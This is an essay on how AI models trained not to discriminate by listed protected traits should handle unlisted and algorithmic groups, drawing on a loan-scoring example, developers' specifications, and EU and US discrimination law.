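# How AI models trained to protect listed groups should treat people sorted into new ones

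## Rules about protected groups and the people they leave out

Companies that build large language models train them not to discriminate by race, sex, religion and a handful of other traits. Most of these traits come from anti-discrimination law. Computer systems also sort people by traits that appear in no statute and in few companies' rules, such as which browser they use or how fast they scroll, and this can affect who gets a job or a loan. When a model has to handle such a group, it must extend what it learned about the listed traits. How it should do that depends on why discriminating by those traits is wrong.

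In an invented example, a bank uses a language model to score loan applications from 0 to 100. The data includes the time each applicant filled in the online form. In the bank's records, 8 in 100 people who applied between midnight and 5 a.m. defaulted, compared with 5 in 100 of everyone else. The model takes ten points off every application completed during those hours, and none of its training rules covers the time of application. Some of these applicants are nurses coming off a shift, some have a new baby, and some put the form off all day. No one will tell them about the deduction, though 92 in 100 of them would have repaid.

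### The basic terms

Treating people differently is common and usually harmless. Wachter and Sutcliffe (2022), in *How can we protect members of algorithmic groups from AI-generated unfair outcomes?*, contrast a job advertisement for Spanish speakers, which the law allows, with one for applicants under thirty, which it doesn't. Age is a *protected attribute*, a trait that a law or a developer's rule forbids people to hold against others. A model's *list* is the set of protected attributes named in its training rules.

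A bank that turns a woman down because she is a woman commits *direct discrimination*. An employer commits *indirect discrimination* if it sets a minimum height for every applicant, the rule excludes far more women than men, and the employer can't show that the job requires it, even though the rule doesn't mention sex. The roughly equivalent American legal terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact.

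*Statistical discrimination* means treating a person according to what is generally true of a group they belong to. The midnight deduction is an example, and so is a higher car insurance premium for young men. The premium is also direct discrimination wherever the law protects age or sex, so the categories overlap. The statistics behind such a decision may be accurate, as we assume the bank's are, but their accuracy doesn't settle whether the ten-point deduction is fair to the ninety-two.

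A *proxy* is an unlisted trait that stands in for a listed one because the two are correlated. A postcode can be a proxy for race. The hour of an application could be a proxy too. If most people who apply at night work night shifts, and most night-shift workers in that city come from one country, the deduction falls mainly on people of one national origin, and the bank has a familiar legal problem. To rule out proxies, suppose the bank has checked and found that its midnight applicants match its other applicants on every listed trait. They are then an *unlisted group*, people who share a trait that is neither listed nor a proxy for a listed one.

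### Groups that the law doesn't name and groups that nobody can

Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar at the University of Oxford, uses the term *algorithmic group* in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) for a group that an AI system creates or uses to make decisions about people, and she distinguishes two kinds.

Wachter calls a group *non-protected* if people can understand what defines it but equality law doesn't cover it. The usual example is dog owners, and others include video gamers, gamblers, sad teenagers, single parents and the poor. The dog owners come from a 2014 US Federal Trade Commission report on companies that trade in personal data. The companies' interest categories also included "Winter Activity Enthusiast" and "Heavy Facebook User".

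An *incomprehensible* group has a defining feature or membership rule that no human can interpret. Wachter's examples of the data used to form such groups include single pixels, mouse movements and web history.

The midnight applicants are a non-protected group because anyone can understand what they have in common. The case would fall into a different category if the model received no time stamp, only a label, "cluster 14", which another program had computed from the pauses between keystrokes and the path of the cursor. The people in cluster 14 also have something in common, but there is no word for it. This is a problem for any remedy that adds groups to a list, because each entry has to be put into words.

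Adding groups to a protected list is slow, even when there are words for them. According to Wachter, algorithmic groups currently have legal protection only if they can be mapped onto a group the law already covers, which is rarely possible, and the European Court of Justice has long opposed adding new grounds. These groups can also disappear within days. In the interview with Sutcliffe, Wachter imagines someone who loses a job today over their choice of browser and tomorrow over their shopping habits. Wachter thinks it would be "mad to ban all attempts at grouping", but would ask decision-makers to justify using a grouping that people can't control and that affects their life chances.

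Wachter writes about courts and legislatures, and applying the argument to a language model is a further step. The problem is more pressing for a model because it has to score the application it is given, with or without the deduction, whereas a court that finds no protected ground can dismiss the claim and leave the matter to parliament.

### How a model acquires a rule

Developers begin by writing down how their models should behave. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a "constitution" of behavioural principles, according to *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow their developers' specifications.

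The developer then has to train the model to follow the document. One way is to fine-tune the model on example answers that comply, which makes similar answers more likely. Another is to have the model produce several answers, have a person or a second model grade them against the rules, and train the model towards the answers that scored well. Neither method works perfectly. OpenAI acknowledged in its October 2025 Spec that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document.

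*SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes one such procedure in enough detail to trace how a rule enters a model's training. The researchers wanted to make models more helpful on sensitive questions without making them less safe. They wrote eleven general guidelines under the supervision of a philosophy professor, then had another model turn these into specific rules for each category of harm, including "Fairness & Justice". The model in training receives a sensitive prompt with the rules and rewrites the prompt into a safer one that keeps the user's legitimate need. It then revises its own first answer using the rewritten prompt. A judge model discards every revision that isn't more helpful than the first answer. The researchers fine-tune the model on the remaining revisions, each paired with its *original* prompt.

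In the last step, the model trains on pairs that don't contain the rules. It learns a rule about postcodes, for example, only through answers that the rule helped to shape. Even a developer with a very clear principle in mind may therefore give the model only a set of cases that the principle covers, leaving it to infer the principle from them.

### What developers have written

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since replaced, deals with unfair treatment in two main places. One is a section headed "Uphold fairness", which applies when the model helps someone make a decision. Under this section, the model should not discriminate or show preference based on "demographic details or protected traits" unless law or context requires it. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to grade a proof of the Pythagorean theorem, once under the name Mike and once under the name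 Maria. Because the proof is the same, giving Mike a 5 and Maria a 4.5 breaks the rule.

The section on hateful content lists "race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability, etc." The "etc." shows that OpenAI didn't mean the five named traits to be the only ones, but it doesn't show how to extend the list.

OpenAI's examples are more informative than its list of protected groups. In one, a user asks for a classified ad for a fun, active roommate in Brooklyn and adds "No white people." The model should write the ad but leave out the exclusion. When another user makes the same request but adds "No parents," the model should write the ad as asked, and OpenAI marks a refusal as a violation. In an example labeled "non-protected characteristics," a short, balding computer science professor asks for a roast, and the model should write one.

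Parents are an awkward example of an unprotected group, because whether a trait counts as protected depends on the list used. The US Fair Housing Act, for instance, generally forbids landlords to turn away families with children, though choosing a roommate is different from renting out a flat.

The fairness and hateful-content sections are both what OpenAI calls root-level rules, which neither the business deploying the model nor its users can switch off. Below that level, the model should generally do what the business tells it. So if the bank instructs the model to deduct ten points for late applications, the outcome under the 2025 wording depends on whether the fairness rule covers the hour at which someone applies. The hour is hardly a demographic detail, but the same section opens by telling the model to uphold fairness by "considering relevant context and ignoring irrelevant details",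 an instruction that lists no groups and could protect anybody. It is then hard to say whether the hour is relevant, because it slightly predicts default but has no obvious connection with anyone's willingness to repay.

OpenAI issued the current Spec on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need to use good judgment where their instructions don't explicitly address the situation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new Spec similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice, and quoted a passage that applies directly to the midnight applicants. In it, OpenAI warns that a model which follows instructions only literally will fail in cases that its "governors did not fully anticipate". It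 warns equally against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants, and applies both warnings to its own instructions as well as users' requests. A model risks the first mistake if it ignores the midnight applicants because no rule names them, and the second if it quietly overrides the bank based on a theory of fairness that nobody gave it.

Anthropic's approach relies less on rules of this sort. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with the Claude constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. The question arises differently under that approach, but a model that tries to act like a fair person still needs some idea of whether a fair person would take the ten points off.

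The rules in *SHARD* are longer and more explicit than OpenAI's. OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 wrote the set that Manoranjan and colleagues used, and its fairness category has fifteen rules. Requests to rank, exclude or profile people, or to allocate opportunities among them, must not rest on protected characteristics or "close proxies for them". Another rule lists names, language, accent, zip code, religion, disability status and family structure as proxies. The list is slightly odd, because religion and disability are themselves on most lists of protected characteristics, and family structure is close to what OpenAI's "no parents" example allows.

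Most of the fifteen rules would not help the midnight applicants, because the hour is neither a protected characteristic nor, by stipulation, a proxy for one. But one rule says that when a user wants decision rules for lending, employment, housing or several other fields, the model should steer towards factors relevant to the task and also exclude protected traits and unjustified proxies. If relevance is read as a separate requirement, it protects every applicant, including those outside the listed groups.

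Manoranjan and colleagues also had a second model, Llama 3.3, write rules from the same general guidelines, and its rules differ from GPT-5.4's in what they count as unfair treatment. They never mention proxies, and they refer to "specific groups", "marginalized communities" and "systemic inequalities". The philosophy professor, who didn't know which model had written which set, found both reasonable and preferred GPT-5.4's as more precise. The experiments measured how helpful and safe the trained models' answers were, so they don't show how a model trained this way would treat an unlisted group.

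### One list, many principles

Suppose a developer's list has seven entries: race, sex, religion, disability, age, national origin and sexual orientation. The model trains on thousands of cases in which it treats people alike across all seven. The principle it *should* learn from those cases and apply to new ones is its *generalisation target*. There are at least six candidates, and they lead to different conclusions about the bank.

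- **Only these seven.** Lawmakers or developers settled the list, and everything off it is permitted. The deduction stands.
- **Traits like these.** The seven are samples of a wider family. If the family resemblance is a history of exclusion, the midnight applicants don't belong, since nobody has ever persecuted people for doing their paperwork late. If the resemblance is that the trait has no bearing on merit, they might.
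- **Whatever demeans.** Discrimination is wrong when it treats people as inferior. A deduction that falls out of default statistics expresses no contempt for anyone, so it probably stands. It would look different if the bank's reason were that respectable people are asleep by then.
- **Whatever harms.** Here the answer waits on facts about consequences. Ten points at one bank may cost an applicant an afternoon. If every lender buys the same software, it may cost them the house.
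- **Whatever people cannot control.** Anyone can fill in a form at noon, so the hour looks like a free choice. But the applicants don't know that it counts, and people can't steer by a rule they have never heard of. Wachter's idea of artificial immutability builds on this point.
- **Each person on their own evidence.** The bank owes every applicant an assessment of that applicant, whatever groups they fall into. The deduction looks bad, given the ninety-two who would have repaid. Then again, so does a good deal of ordinary credit scoring.

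Each of these has a basis in the philosophy or law of discrimination. They are *accounts*, or theories of what makes discrimination wrong, and most of the philosophers and lawyers who proposed them did not intend them as generalisation targets for a model.

If all six principles give the same verdict on every training case, the cases provide no reason to prefer one of them, and another thousand examples about race won't change that. Only a case on which the principles give different verdicts can help. In practice, the principles fit the training cases less neatly. People do change their religion, which doesn't fit a principle about control well, and nearly everyone who is young will later be old, so age fits poorly alongside race under a principle about lasting exclusion. A model could pick up on such irregularities. But each principle has a standard repair (religion is something that nobody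 should *have* to change), and with these repairs all six principles again cover all seven categories.

OpenAI's two roommate ad requests have the same setting and wording apart from the excluded group, so the setting can't explain why the model should treat them differently. The permitted ad excludes parents, even though they can't stop being parents and the ad denies them a room. It therefore counts against the simplest versions of the control principle and the harm principle, at least for a private user choosing whom to live with. It is compatible with the closed list, with resemblance and with the view that discrimination is wrong when it demeans. This contrast helps narrow down the possible principles, which no number of examples like Mike and Maria could do. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the 2026 Spec is that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers, and so don't teach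 the model what to do in hard cases.

None of this shows which principle a given model has in fact picked up. That is a matter for experiment.

### Deciding, designing and writing

The bank's model was making a decision about a midnight applicant. A model can also encounter these applicants in two other ways, and applying the same principle may mean acting differently in each.

When the model *decides about a person*, as with the grade for Maria's proof or the loan score, its output is the treatment that person receives. If the deduction is unfair, the model itself applies it, possibly with nobody checking each result.

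When a model *designs a scoring rule for someone else*, it doesn't assess the applicants itself. An analyst at the bank uploads five years of repayment data and asks for a formula, and the hour improves the predictions a little. The formula may score a hundred thousand people, so a mistake in it does more damage than a mistake about one of them. The model can also do more to prevent the mistake here. It can point out the variable to the analyst, explain who would be worse off if it were used, and suggest testing whether the formula does nearly as well without it. The bank still makes the choice, which fits OpenAI's warning about models that substitute their own judgment. Several of the *SHARD* rules address this task directly, including one against scoring systems and checklists that increase suspicion of people because of their protected status.

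When a model *writes about a group*, it may not be making a decision about anyone. Suppose the bank's marketing team wants a joke about the sort of person who applies for a loan at two in the morning. Nobody loses a loan over the joke, so the control principle barely applies. The view that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people is the most useful one here, although it gave little reason to object to the ten points.

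Some requests belong to more than one of these tasks. A user who asks a model to write "No parents" in an ad for a room is asking for text and also for help turning people away. OpenAI's 2025 Spec lets the model write the line, but that permission covers only one user's ad for one room. A model would learn the wrong lesson from this example if it took the permission as a general judgment against parents and rated them lower when screening a landlord's applications.

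## Keeping to the list and catching stand-ins for it

The simplest of the six principles protects only the groups on the list. A model that has learned this principle never counts a listed trait against anyone and watches for proxies for those traits. Otherwise it scores applications as instructed, so it still applies the bank's ten-point deduction.

One good reason to keep to the list is predictability, though doing so may look like indifference to the midnight applicants. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, argue that companies need to know in advance where the law limits their freedom to contract, and that members of protected groups also benefit because a named ground is easier to claim in court. Much the same holds for a bank that buys a model. A tester can swap Mike for Maria and work through all seven entries on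 the list, but nobody could test every group a person might belong to. The list also gives a rejected applicant a definite mistake to allege.

A short list also leaves room for ordinary selection. People who have missed three loan payments are an unlisted group, and a lender has to be able to treat them worse than other people to lend sensibly. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that universities select on intelligence and music schools on talent, though nobody chooses to have either. In *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) accepts that insurers also have to separate risks to some extent.

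The strongest argument for keeping to the list is that lawmakers should decide what goes on it. Under the EU treaties, the Union can legislate against discrimination only if the member states' governments agree unanimously and the European Parliament consents, and the treaty article names only six grounds: sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Adding another means persuading a lot of people in public. Lists do grow this way. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, from 2000, includes disability, age and sexual orientation, which the European Convention on Human Rights, from 1950, doesn't mention. A model that starts protecting people who apply for loans at night does so without public agreement, and may affect thousands of loans before anybody notices.

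### Closed, open and mixed lists

Discrimination laws differ in which grounds they cover and in which excuses they accept. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius use both features to sort them.

In a fully closed system, the legislature lists all the grounds and all the exemptions. Most EU directives work like this for direct discrimination. An employer may select by ethnic origin only if the job genuinely requires it or as part of a measure to make up for past disadvantage. A fully open system has neither list. Article 20 of the Charter provides that everyone is equal before the law, which in theory covers the type of car a person drives as well as their religion. Mixed systems lie between the two. Article 14 of the European Convention names a dozen or so grounds and then adds "or other status", which allows the European Court of Human Rights to add grounds by analogy with those listed. Gerards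 and Zuiderveen Borgesius call such a list semi-closed.

Open systems can respond to new kinds of unfairness, but judges must hear trivial complaints, such as one about slightly different taxes on different cars, and companies may wait years for the case law to settle. Closed systems are clearer on paper than in practice. Dutch blood banks used to turn away sexually active gay men because of the risk of HIV, and Dutch equality law had no exemption for public health. The Equal Treatment Commission avoided this problem by deciding that the rule concerned sexual behaviour, so the discrimination was indirect and could be justified. Closed lists are also hard to apply to combinations of grounds. If an employer rejects a lesbian Muslim because she is both, it is unclear whether the exemptions for religion or those for sexual orientation apply.

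For decisions made with AI, Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius recommend a semi-closed list with open-ended justification, so that an organisation might have to give a good reason for any difference its system makes. They concede that this offers less legal certainty.

The EU Court of Justice, which interprets the directives, has treated their lists of protected grounds as closed. In *Chacón Navas* (2006), a Spanish catering company had dismissed a woman who had been off sick for eight months. The Spanish court asked whether sickness counted as a disability or could be added to the directive's grounds. The judges rejected both, holding that courts should not extend an exhaustive list by analogy. In *Kaltoft* (2014), a Danish council had dismissed a childminder who believed his weight was the reason. The judges found no general principle in EU law against discrimination for obesity in employment,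 but said obesity could amount to a disability if it limited a person's full participation in working life over the long term.

So a person outside the list can still gain protection by showing a close enough connection with something on it, though how close is uncertain. According to Privacy-Web's *Algoritmische discriminatie in Europa*, the same court refused in *Jyske Finans* (2017) to treat a person's country of birth as a proxy for ethnic origin.

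### How to recognise a proxy

Now suppose the bank's check was wrong, and many of the midnight applicants belong to one immigrant community whose members often work night shifts. The bank has 6,600 applications on file.

| | Applied at night | Applied by day |
|---|---|---|
| From the community | 400 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 200 | 5,000 |
| Share who defaulted | 8% | 5% |

A search for proxies begins with correlation. Two thirds of the night applicants come from the community, compared with one sixth of the day applicants. That is reason to suspect that the time of application is a proxy, but not enough to exclude it, because a model that excluded every input correlated with race would have almost none left. Nearly all the inputs to an algorithm correlate with race, as Yang and Dobbie (2020) argue in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*.

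The next step is to hold legitimate factors constant. Suppose repayment depends on how much applicants already owe. Of those with heavy debts, 12 in 100 default, and of those with light debts, 2 in 100, regardless of when they apply or which group they belong to. Four fifths of the community's applicants have heavy debts, compared with one fifth of everyone else. Within each group, applicants with heavy debts are no more likely than those with light debts to apply at night. These figures reproduce the bank's 8% and 5% exactly, so its statistics were right. But among people with the same debts, the hour doesn't predict default. The deduction still takes an average of 2.9 points off applicants from the community, and 0.4 off everyone else with the same debts.

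That remaining gap of 2.5 points violates conditional demographic parity, which requires that groups fare equally once legitimate factors are accounted for. The result depends on what counts as legitimate. If the bank got the hour accepted as a legitimate factor, the calculation would no longer show a gap, but each applicant would still lose as many points as before.

The next route is causal, and involves working out why the hour seemed to predict default. *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence* (Prince, 2020) sets two conditions for proxy discrimination. A neutral trait must harm a protected class disproportionately, and it must be useful because it correlates with the forbidden characteristic. The hour meets both. In the community, 10 in 100 default whether they apply by day or by night, and among everyone else 4 in 100 do, so the hour adds nothing once national origin is known.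 But it also adds nothing once debt is known, so by the same reasoning it is a proxy for debt, which banks may use. Here the bank can avoid the argument by scoring debt directly and dropping the hour, which loses no accuracy.

In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) examined premiums quoted by 34 car insurers in Illinois. After controlling for risk and geography, they found that people in minority zip codes paid between $34 and $158 a year more than people in comparable white ones, and every insurer failed the parity test. To look for proxies, they compared regressions with and without the protected attribute and measured how much the weight on a rating factor changed. The usual formula for the uncertainty in that change treats the regressions as independent, although both are fitted to the same prices. Using that formula, they flagged no insurers, but with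 a corrected one they found a statistically significant change at all 34. At 16 of them, the change was also large enough to matter by their threshold. Their data covered zip codes rather than individual customers and used an estimate of race, so they present the results as an illustration of the method, not a verdict on any company.

A language model scoring a single application can't run any of these tests, because it has no other applicants to compare and often no record of the listed trait. A model designing a formula for the bank's analyst is better placed because it has the repayment data. However, Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that many European organisations may not hold data on traits such as ethnicity, because data protection law restricts its use. Deleting the listed trait doesn't solve the problem. In a simulation in *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized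 Sensitive Attributes* (2025), leaving gender out of the pricing model still produced discriminatory premiums, because smoking status depended partly on gender.

### Why the tests disagree

In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (2025), the American legal scholar Deborah Hellman doubts that any statistical test can settle what a proxy is. She discusses a life insurer whose algorithm charges more to members of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. The law in the example forbids the insurer to use genes, and membership predicts claims only because it correlates with them, so a test like Prince's catches it. The same test misses a lender that uses zip codes and so turns away Black and Latino borrowers, because zip codes also reflect wealth and income and would still predict repayment with race held constant.

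A historical test gives the right answer about the lender. In the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson's version, a trait is a proxy if it picks out certain people because of a chain of causes that began with discrimination against them. But that test probably misses the Facebook group, because people might join such a group even in a society that had never mistreated anyone for their genes. The test in American constitutional law is based on intention instead. Massachusetts gave veterans a lifetime preference for civil service jobs when nearly 98% of veterans were men. In *Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that this was not sex discrimination unless the legislature had chosen the preference because of its effect on women. Under that test, almost nothing a machine learning system uses would count as a proxy, since hardly anyone tells these systems to exclude a protected group.

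In the bank's case, the hour is a proxy under the statistical test but not under the intentional one. Under the historical test, it is a proxy if the community works nights because daytime employers turned its members away, but not if they work nights because a warehouse happened to open nearby.

Hellman answers that calling a trait a proxy means saying we should treat it as if it were the protected one, and that to justify this we need to know what discrimination is and why the original trait is protected. This is a problem for the closed-list principle, which was appealing because a model could apply the list without a theory of why discrimination is wrong. Hellman's argument implies that the model needs such a theory to police proxies. A model could keep to the listed traits and ignore proxies, but then anyone could evade the list by sorting people by postcode instead.

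The philosopher Lily Hu (2024), in *What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, asks when a decision based on a factor correlated with race is a decision based on race. Hu thinks the usual approach, which tries to separate the causal effects of race and decide which of them count, fails because it avoids saying what race is. On Hu's "thick constructivist" account, belonging to a race means occupying a certain social position because of certain physical traits, and statistical regularities show what that position is. If living in particular neighbourhoods is part of being Black in a segregated city, a lender that marks down those neighbourhoods is acting on race itself rather than on a proxy for it.

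That would turn some cases of indirect discrimination into direct discrimination, which is harder to justify. But it is hard to say which correlations make up a social position and which merely accompany it. If all of them make it up, the account faces the problem that nearly everything correlates with race. It also isn't obvious how to extend the account to age or disability, and it wouldn't protect the original midnight applicants, who don't share a social position.

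### The flat at number 83A

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe a real case that seems well suited to testing the closed list. Some Dutch insurers charged more for car insurance if the customer's house number included a letter, such as 4A or 20C. They write that the insurers had presumably found a correlation with accidents, but many people would ask what a house number has to do with driving.

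Reporting from the time offers less evidence than that suggests. DutchNews.nl's *If you live at 83A, your insurance might be more expensive* (2015) reports that the Dutch consumers' association found a man at number 83A in The Hague who paid €105 more than his neighbour at number 83 for the same cover. Of the 31 insurers the association compared in the province of Utrecht, 17 used postcodes and three went as far as using the letter in the house number. One of the three, SNS Reaal, declined to explain the difference on competition grounds. ASR, which was not one of the three, told the association that premiums vary in a street with different sorts of housing. The report doesn't mention an algorithm, accident figures or the residents' ethnicity. It is good evidence of an unexplained price difference, but it gives only weak support to the claim that a machine had discovered a strange pattern.

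ASR's remark also makes it harder to assume that the letter was unrelated to listed traits. If letters mark houses that landlords have split into flats, they may indicate income and, in some cities, ethnic origin. A model working from a closed list would need data on who lives at the lettered addresses before it could judge the extra €105. If the residents were a cross-section of the city, it would accept the charge.

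Here that isn't a terrible result. Twenty-eight of the 31 insurers ignored the letter in the address, so a customer who knew about the problem could probably have found another quote. The consumers' association wanted insurers to be more open and to base their policies on publicly available statistics, which would have helped without making people in lettered flats a protected group. But the man at 83A could hardly look for a different insurer on those grounds until someone told him the letter mattered.

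### People who fall through, and who should catch them

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a more serious case, in which an electricity company demands a €1,000 deposit from people with a certain car, postcode and range of birth years, and €100 from their neighbours. Five in 100 people in this group disappear owing money, and the group matches the country's population on every protected trait. If most of its members are poor, the deposit makes them poorer, and the EU equality directives don't cover poverty. In *Challenging Algorithmic Profiling*, Mann and Matzner (2020) argue that such cases will become more common because profiling sorts people by patterns with little or no intuitive meaning, and they want anti-discrimination law to cover these cases.

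A defender of the closed list can agree that the deposit is unfair and that legislatures should address it, which they can do without adding groups. The Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, found that nearly half the insurers it examined earned higher margins on loyal customers in at least one group of products. Its report *Een eerlijke premie voor loyale verzekerden* (2025) treated this as a possible breach of the rules on fair treatment of customers, which don't require loyalty to be a protected characteristic.

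The strength of this reply depends on whether legislatures do act. An EU directive proposed in 2008 would extend protection from discrimination by religion, disability, age and sexual orientation beyond employment. It was still waiting for unanimous agreement in 2025, even though those traits were already on the EU's list. A group like cluster 14 has no prospect of its own statute, so only a general rule about how companies may sort people could protect it.

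The democratic argument also supports the law's list better than a developer's, because nobody elected the staff who write OpenAI's rules. If a model should defer to elected bodies, it should presumably follow the law where its user is. For an American landlord, that generally means protecting families with children, even if the developer's list leaves them out.

Deferring to the law is harder when governments disagree about proxies. In April 2025, the US president issued an executive order directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. That December, the Justice Department withdrew its disparate-impact regulations for recipients of federal funds. These measures don't repeal the statutes, and workers and tenants can still bring disparate-impact claims in court. By contrast, Huang and Hooker report that Colorado and New York now require firms to show that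 their pricing systems don't discriminate against protected groups.

Federal officials are still concerned about some uses of proxies. Hellman quotes a July 2025 memorandum in which the Attorney General warned recipients of federal funds against adopting neutral criteria, such as "lived experience" or geographic targeting, in order to advantage or disadvantage people by protected characteristics. That is close to the test in *Feeney*. On this approach, a bank that uses the hour without such a purpose runs little risk of federal action, while one that picks criteria in order to help the night-shift community may face it.

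In the same month, another executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma to avoid. Under the order, developers shouldn't deliberately build in ideological judgments unless a user prompts them or can readily see them. The order governs federal purchasing, not how a private bank's model treats applicants, but a model that silently added groups to its list would be hard to reconcile with it.

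In the EU, intention matters much less. A regulator can fine an organisation for indirect discrimination that its AI system accidentally caused, according to Zuiderveen Borgesius, Baranowska and colleagues (2024). The EU's AI Act, which takes effect in stages, classifies credit scoring as high-risk and requires developers of such systems to check their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The Act doesn't add a protected ground, but it does mean that a bank in Frankfurt has to look for the pattern in the table above, while a bank in Ohio faces less federal pressure to do so.

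None of these laws gives a model the authority to protect a new group against its operator's instructions, but they don't stop it from giving its opinion. When the hour stands in for national origin, a model that keeps to its list can tell the analyst that the variable adds nothing once debts are in the formula, and recommend leaving it out. In the original example, the hour adds a little and doesn't stand in for any group, so the same model has no objection.

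## Extending protection by resemblance to listed groups

A model could instead treat the groups on its list as examples, and protect a new group if it shares whatever race, sex, religion and the other entries have in common. This is the natural reading of the "etc." in OpenAI's 2025 list and the "or other status" at the end of Article 14. This approach would also give a model a reason to question the bank's ten-point deduction before any legislature addressed it, if people who apply for loans at midnight are enough like the groups on the list.

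European and North American scholarship gives different answers about how a group must resemble the listed ones to qualify for protection. Wachter sorted these answers into four marks. A group may have a trait that its members can't change, or shouldn't have to. The trait may be irrelevant to merit. The group may have a history of oppression or stigma. Or it may be *socially salient*, which means, roughly, that belonging to it affects how people deal with one another in many parts of life. Scholars disagree about which of these matter and whether a group needs more than one.

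### Traits people can't change, or shouldn't have to

The immutability test rests on the idea that nobody should lose out because of something they did nothing to acquire and cannot change. *But some groups are more equal than others* (2011), which argues against restricting the concept of discrimination to particular groups, points out that this conflates how a person got a trait with whether they could lose it. Disability is on the list even though it can fail either condition. A reckless driver who crashes may be responsible for a disability that no doctor can cure. Someone else may have a disability through no fault of their own and turn down a treatment that would remove it.

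Neither claim fits the rest of the list very well. Religion clearly doesn't fit, because people convert. Nobody chooses their year of birth, yet no statute protects people whose birth years have digits that add up to an odd number. As Wachter notes, hardly anyone objects to the minimum working age, even though children can't change their age.

The usual way to fit religion into a rule that protects unchosen traits is to also protect choices too important for anyone to have to reverse, which covers pregnancy as well. The legal theorist Tarunabh Khaitan covers both kinds of characteristic with one formula. As Wachter describes it, the law protects groups whose defining characteristic is either morally irrelevant, like ethnicity, or valuable, like faith.

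Most algorithmic groups fall between the two. The hour at which someone fills in a form, for example, is neither fixed nor fundamental. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky, whom Wachter cites, discusses an almost identical case. He concludes that a system that uses people's sleeping habits falls outside discrimination law because those habits aren't central to anyone's self-determination. That seems right for an applicant who put the form off all day, but less obviously right for one who is awake at two because of a new baby, since having a child is about as fundamental a choice as people make. The bank groups both applicants by the hour, regardless of why they applied then.

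Cluster 14 looks more promising at first, since few people could change the rhythm of their typing if they tried. The trouble is that immutability alone lets in too much, such as the talent by which music schools select. (Wachter's own proposal, artificial immutability, concerns control over how a system uses a trait, which is a different matter from whether the trait itself can change.)

*But some groups are more equal than others* adopts the philosopher Tom Campbell's view that what matters is whether a requirement is proper, not whether a person could meet it. When a firm rejects an applicant for being Black, the objection is that it had no business requiring applicants to be white. It would be strange to complain that the applicant had no opportunity to become white. A school, however, may reasonably prefer a teacher whose accent the pupils can understand, even though accents are hard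 to change.

### Traits with no bearing on merit

If what matters is whether a requirement is proper, the listed traits may belong together because they are irrelevant to the decisions people use them for. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt wrote that respecting people means dealing with them only on the basis of what is relevant to the matter in hand. Others put the point in terms of merit. Alan Goldman, for instance, held that the most competent candidates have a prima facie right to the position, according to the 2020 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* entry.

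Irrelevance is neither necessary nor sufficient for discrimination. The legal philosopher John Gardner gives the example of a restaurant owner who turns Black customers away because the other customers are racists who would otherwise stop coming. Race is relevant to the owner's takings, but the refusal is still discrimination. The current *Discrimination* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an employer who picks between applicants by flipping a coin. The result has nothing to do with anybody's merits, but the loser hasn't suffered discrimination. Gardner also denies that people owe one another a general duty to be rational. If that is right, a private employer who hires by star sign acts irrationally but doesn't necessarily wrong anyone.

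Wachter thinks that AI makes relevance useless for deciding which groups to protect. AI systems are meant to find correlations where people would see no connection. If one finds that people who like the colour green are better at repaying loans, then liking green is relevant to lending. The same holds for every other trait the system picks up, since it picks up traits because they predict something, so a rule that protected people only from irrelevant criteria would protect no algorithmic group.

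This argument works if relevance just means correlation, but we don't have to accept that definition. In the version of the bank's case where the night applicants came largely from one immigrant community, the hour of application stopped predicting default once the analyst held debts constant. A lender who wanted some explanation of why a trait should matter would reject many of the correlations a machine finds, possibly including the preference for green. The original midnight applicants are harder to help this way, because in their case the hour does improve the forecast a little and nobody knows why.

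Extending a list is also difficult because a trait's relevance depends on the decision being made. Race is irrelevant to a loan, but a film director casting Napoleon may reasonably consider it, to use an example from *But some groups are more equal than others*. A model that learned to ask whether each factor was relevant would have a useful habit, but still no way to tell which new groups belong on the list.

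### A history of oppression or stigma

Patrick Shin, a legal scholar cited in Wachter's survey, argues that the listed groups, such as those defined by race or religion, resemble each other in how societies have treated them rather than in any shared trait. In his view, they all have a history of suffering serious injustice, and other people readily believe bad things about them.

A group that people began mistreating last year doesn't have a record of mistreatment yet. Two of the writers Wachter discusses adjust the view to include new groups. Khaitan asks whether a disadvantage is likely to last, whether it is more than a minor inconvenience, and whether it usually appears in more than one area of life. Under this test, unattractive people qualify but people with an unusual eye colour don't. The legal scholar Iyiola Solanke starts from stigma and offers ten questions for detecting it, which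 overweight people and people with tattoos could pass. Groups can also stop qualifying, as changing attitudes to divorce show.

The midnight applicants fail Solanke's questions about what a mark means to people. Theirs isn't used as a social label, has no long history as one, and carries no stereotype that makes them seem less human. But the list ends by asking whether the targets suffer exclusion and whether they are blocked from key resources. A loan is a key resource, so the applicants could meet this part of the test if enough lenders made the deduction.

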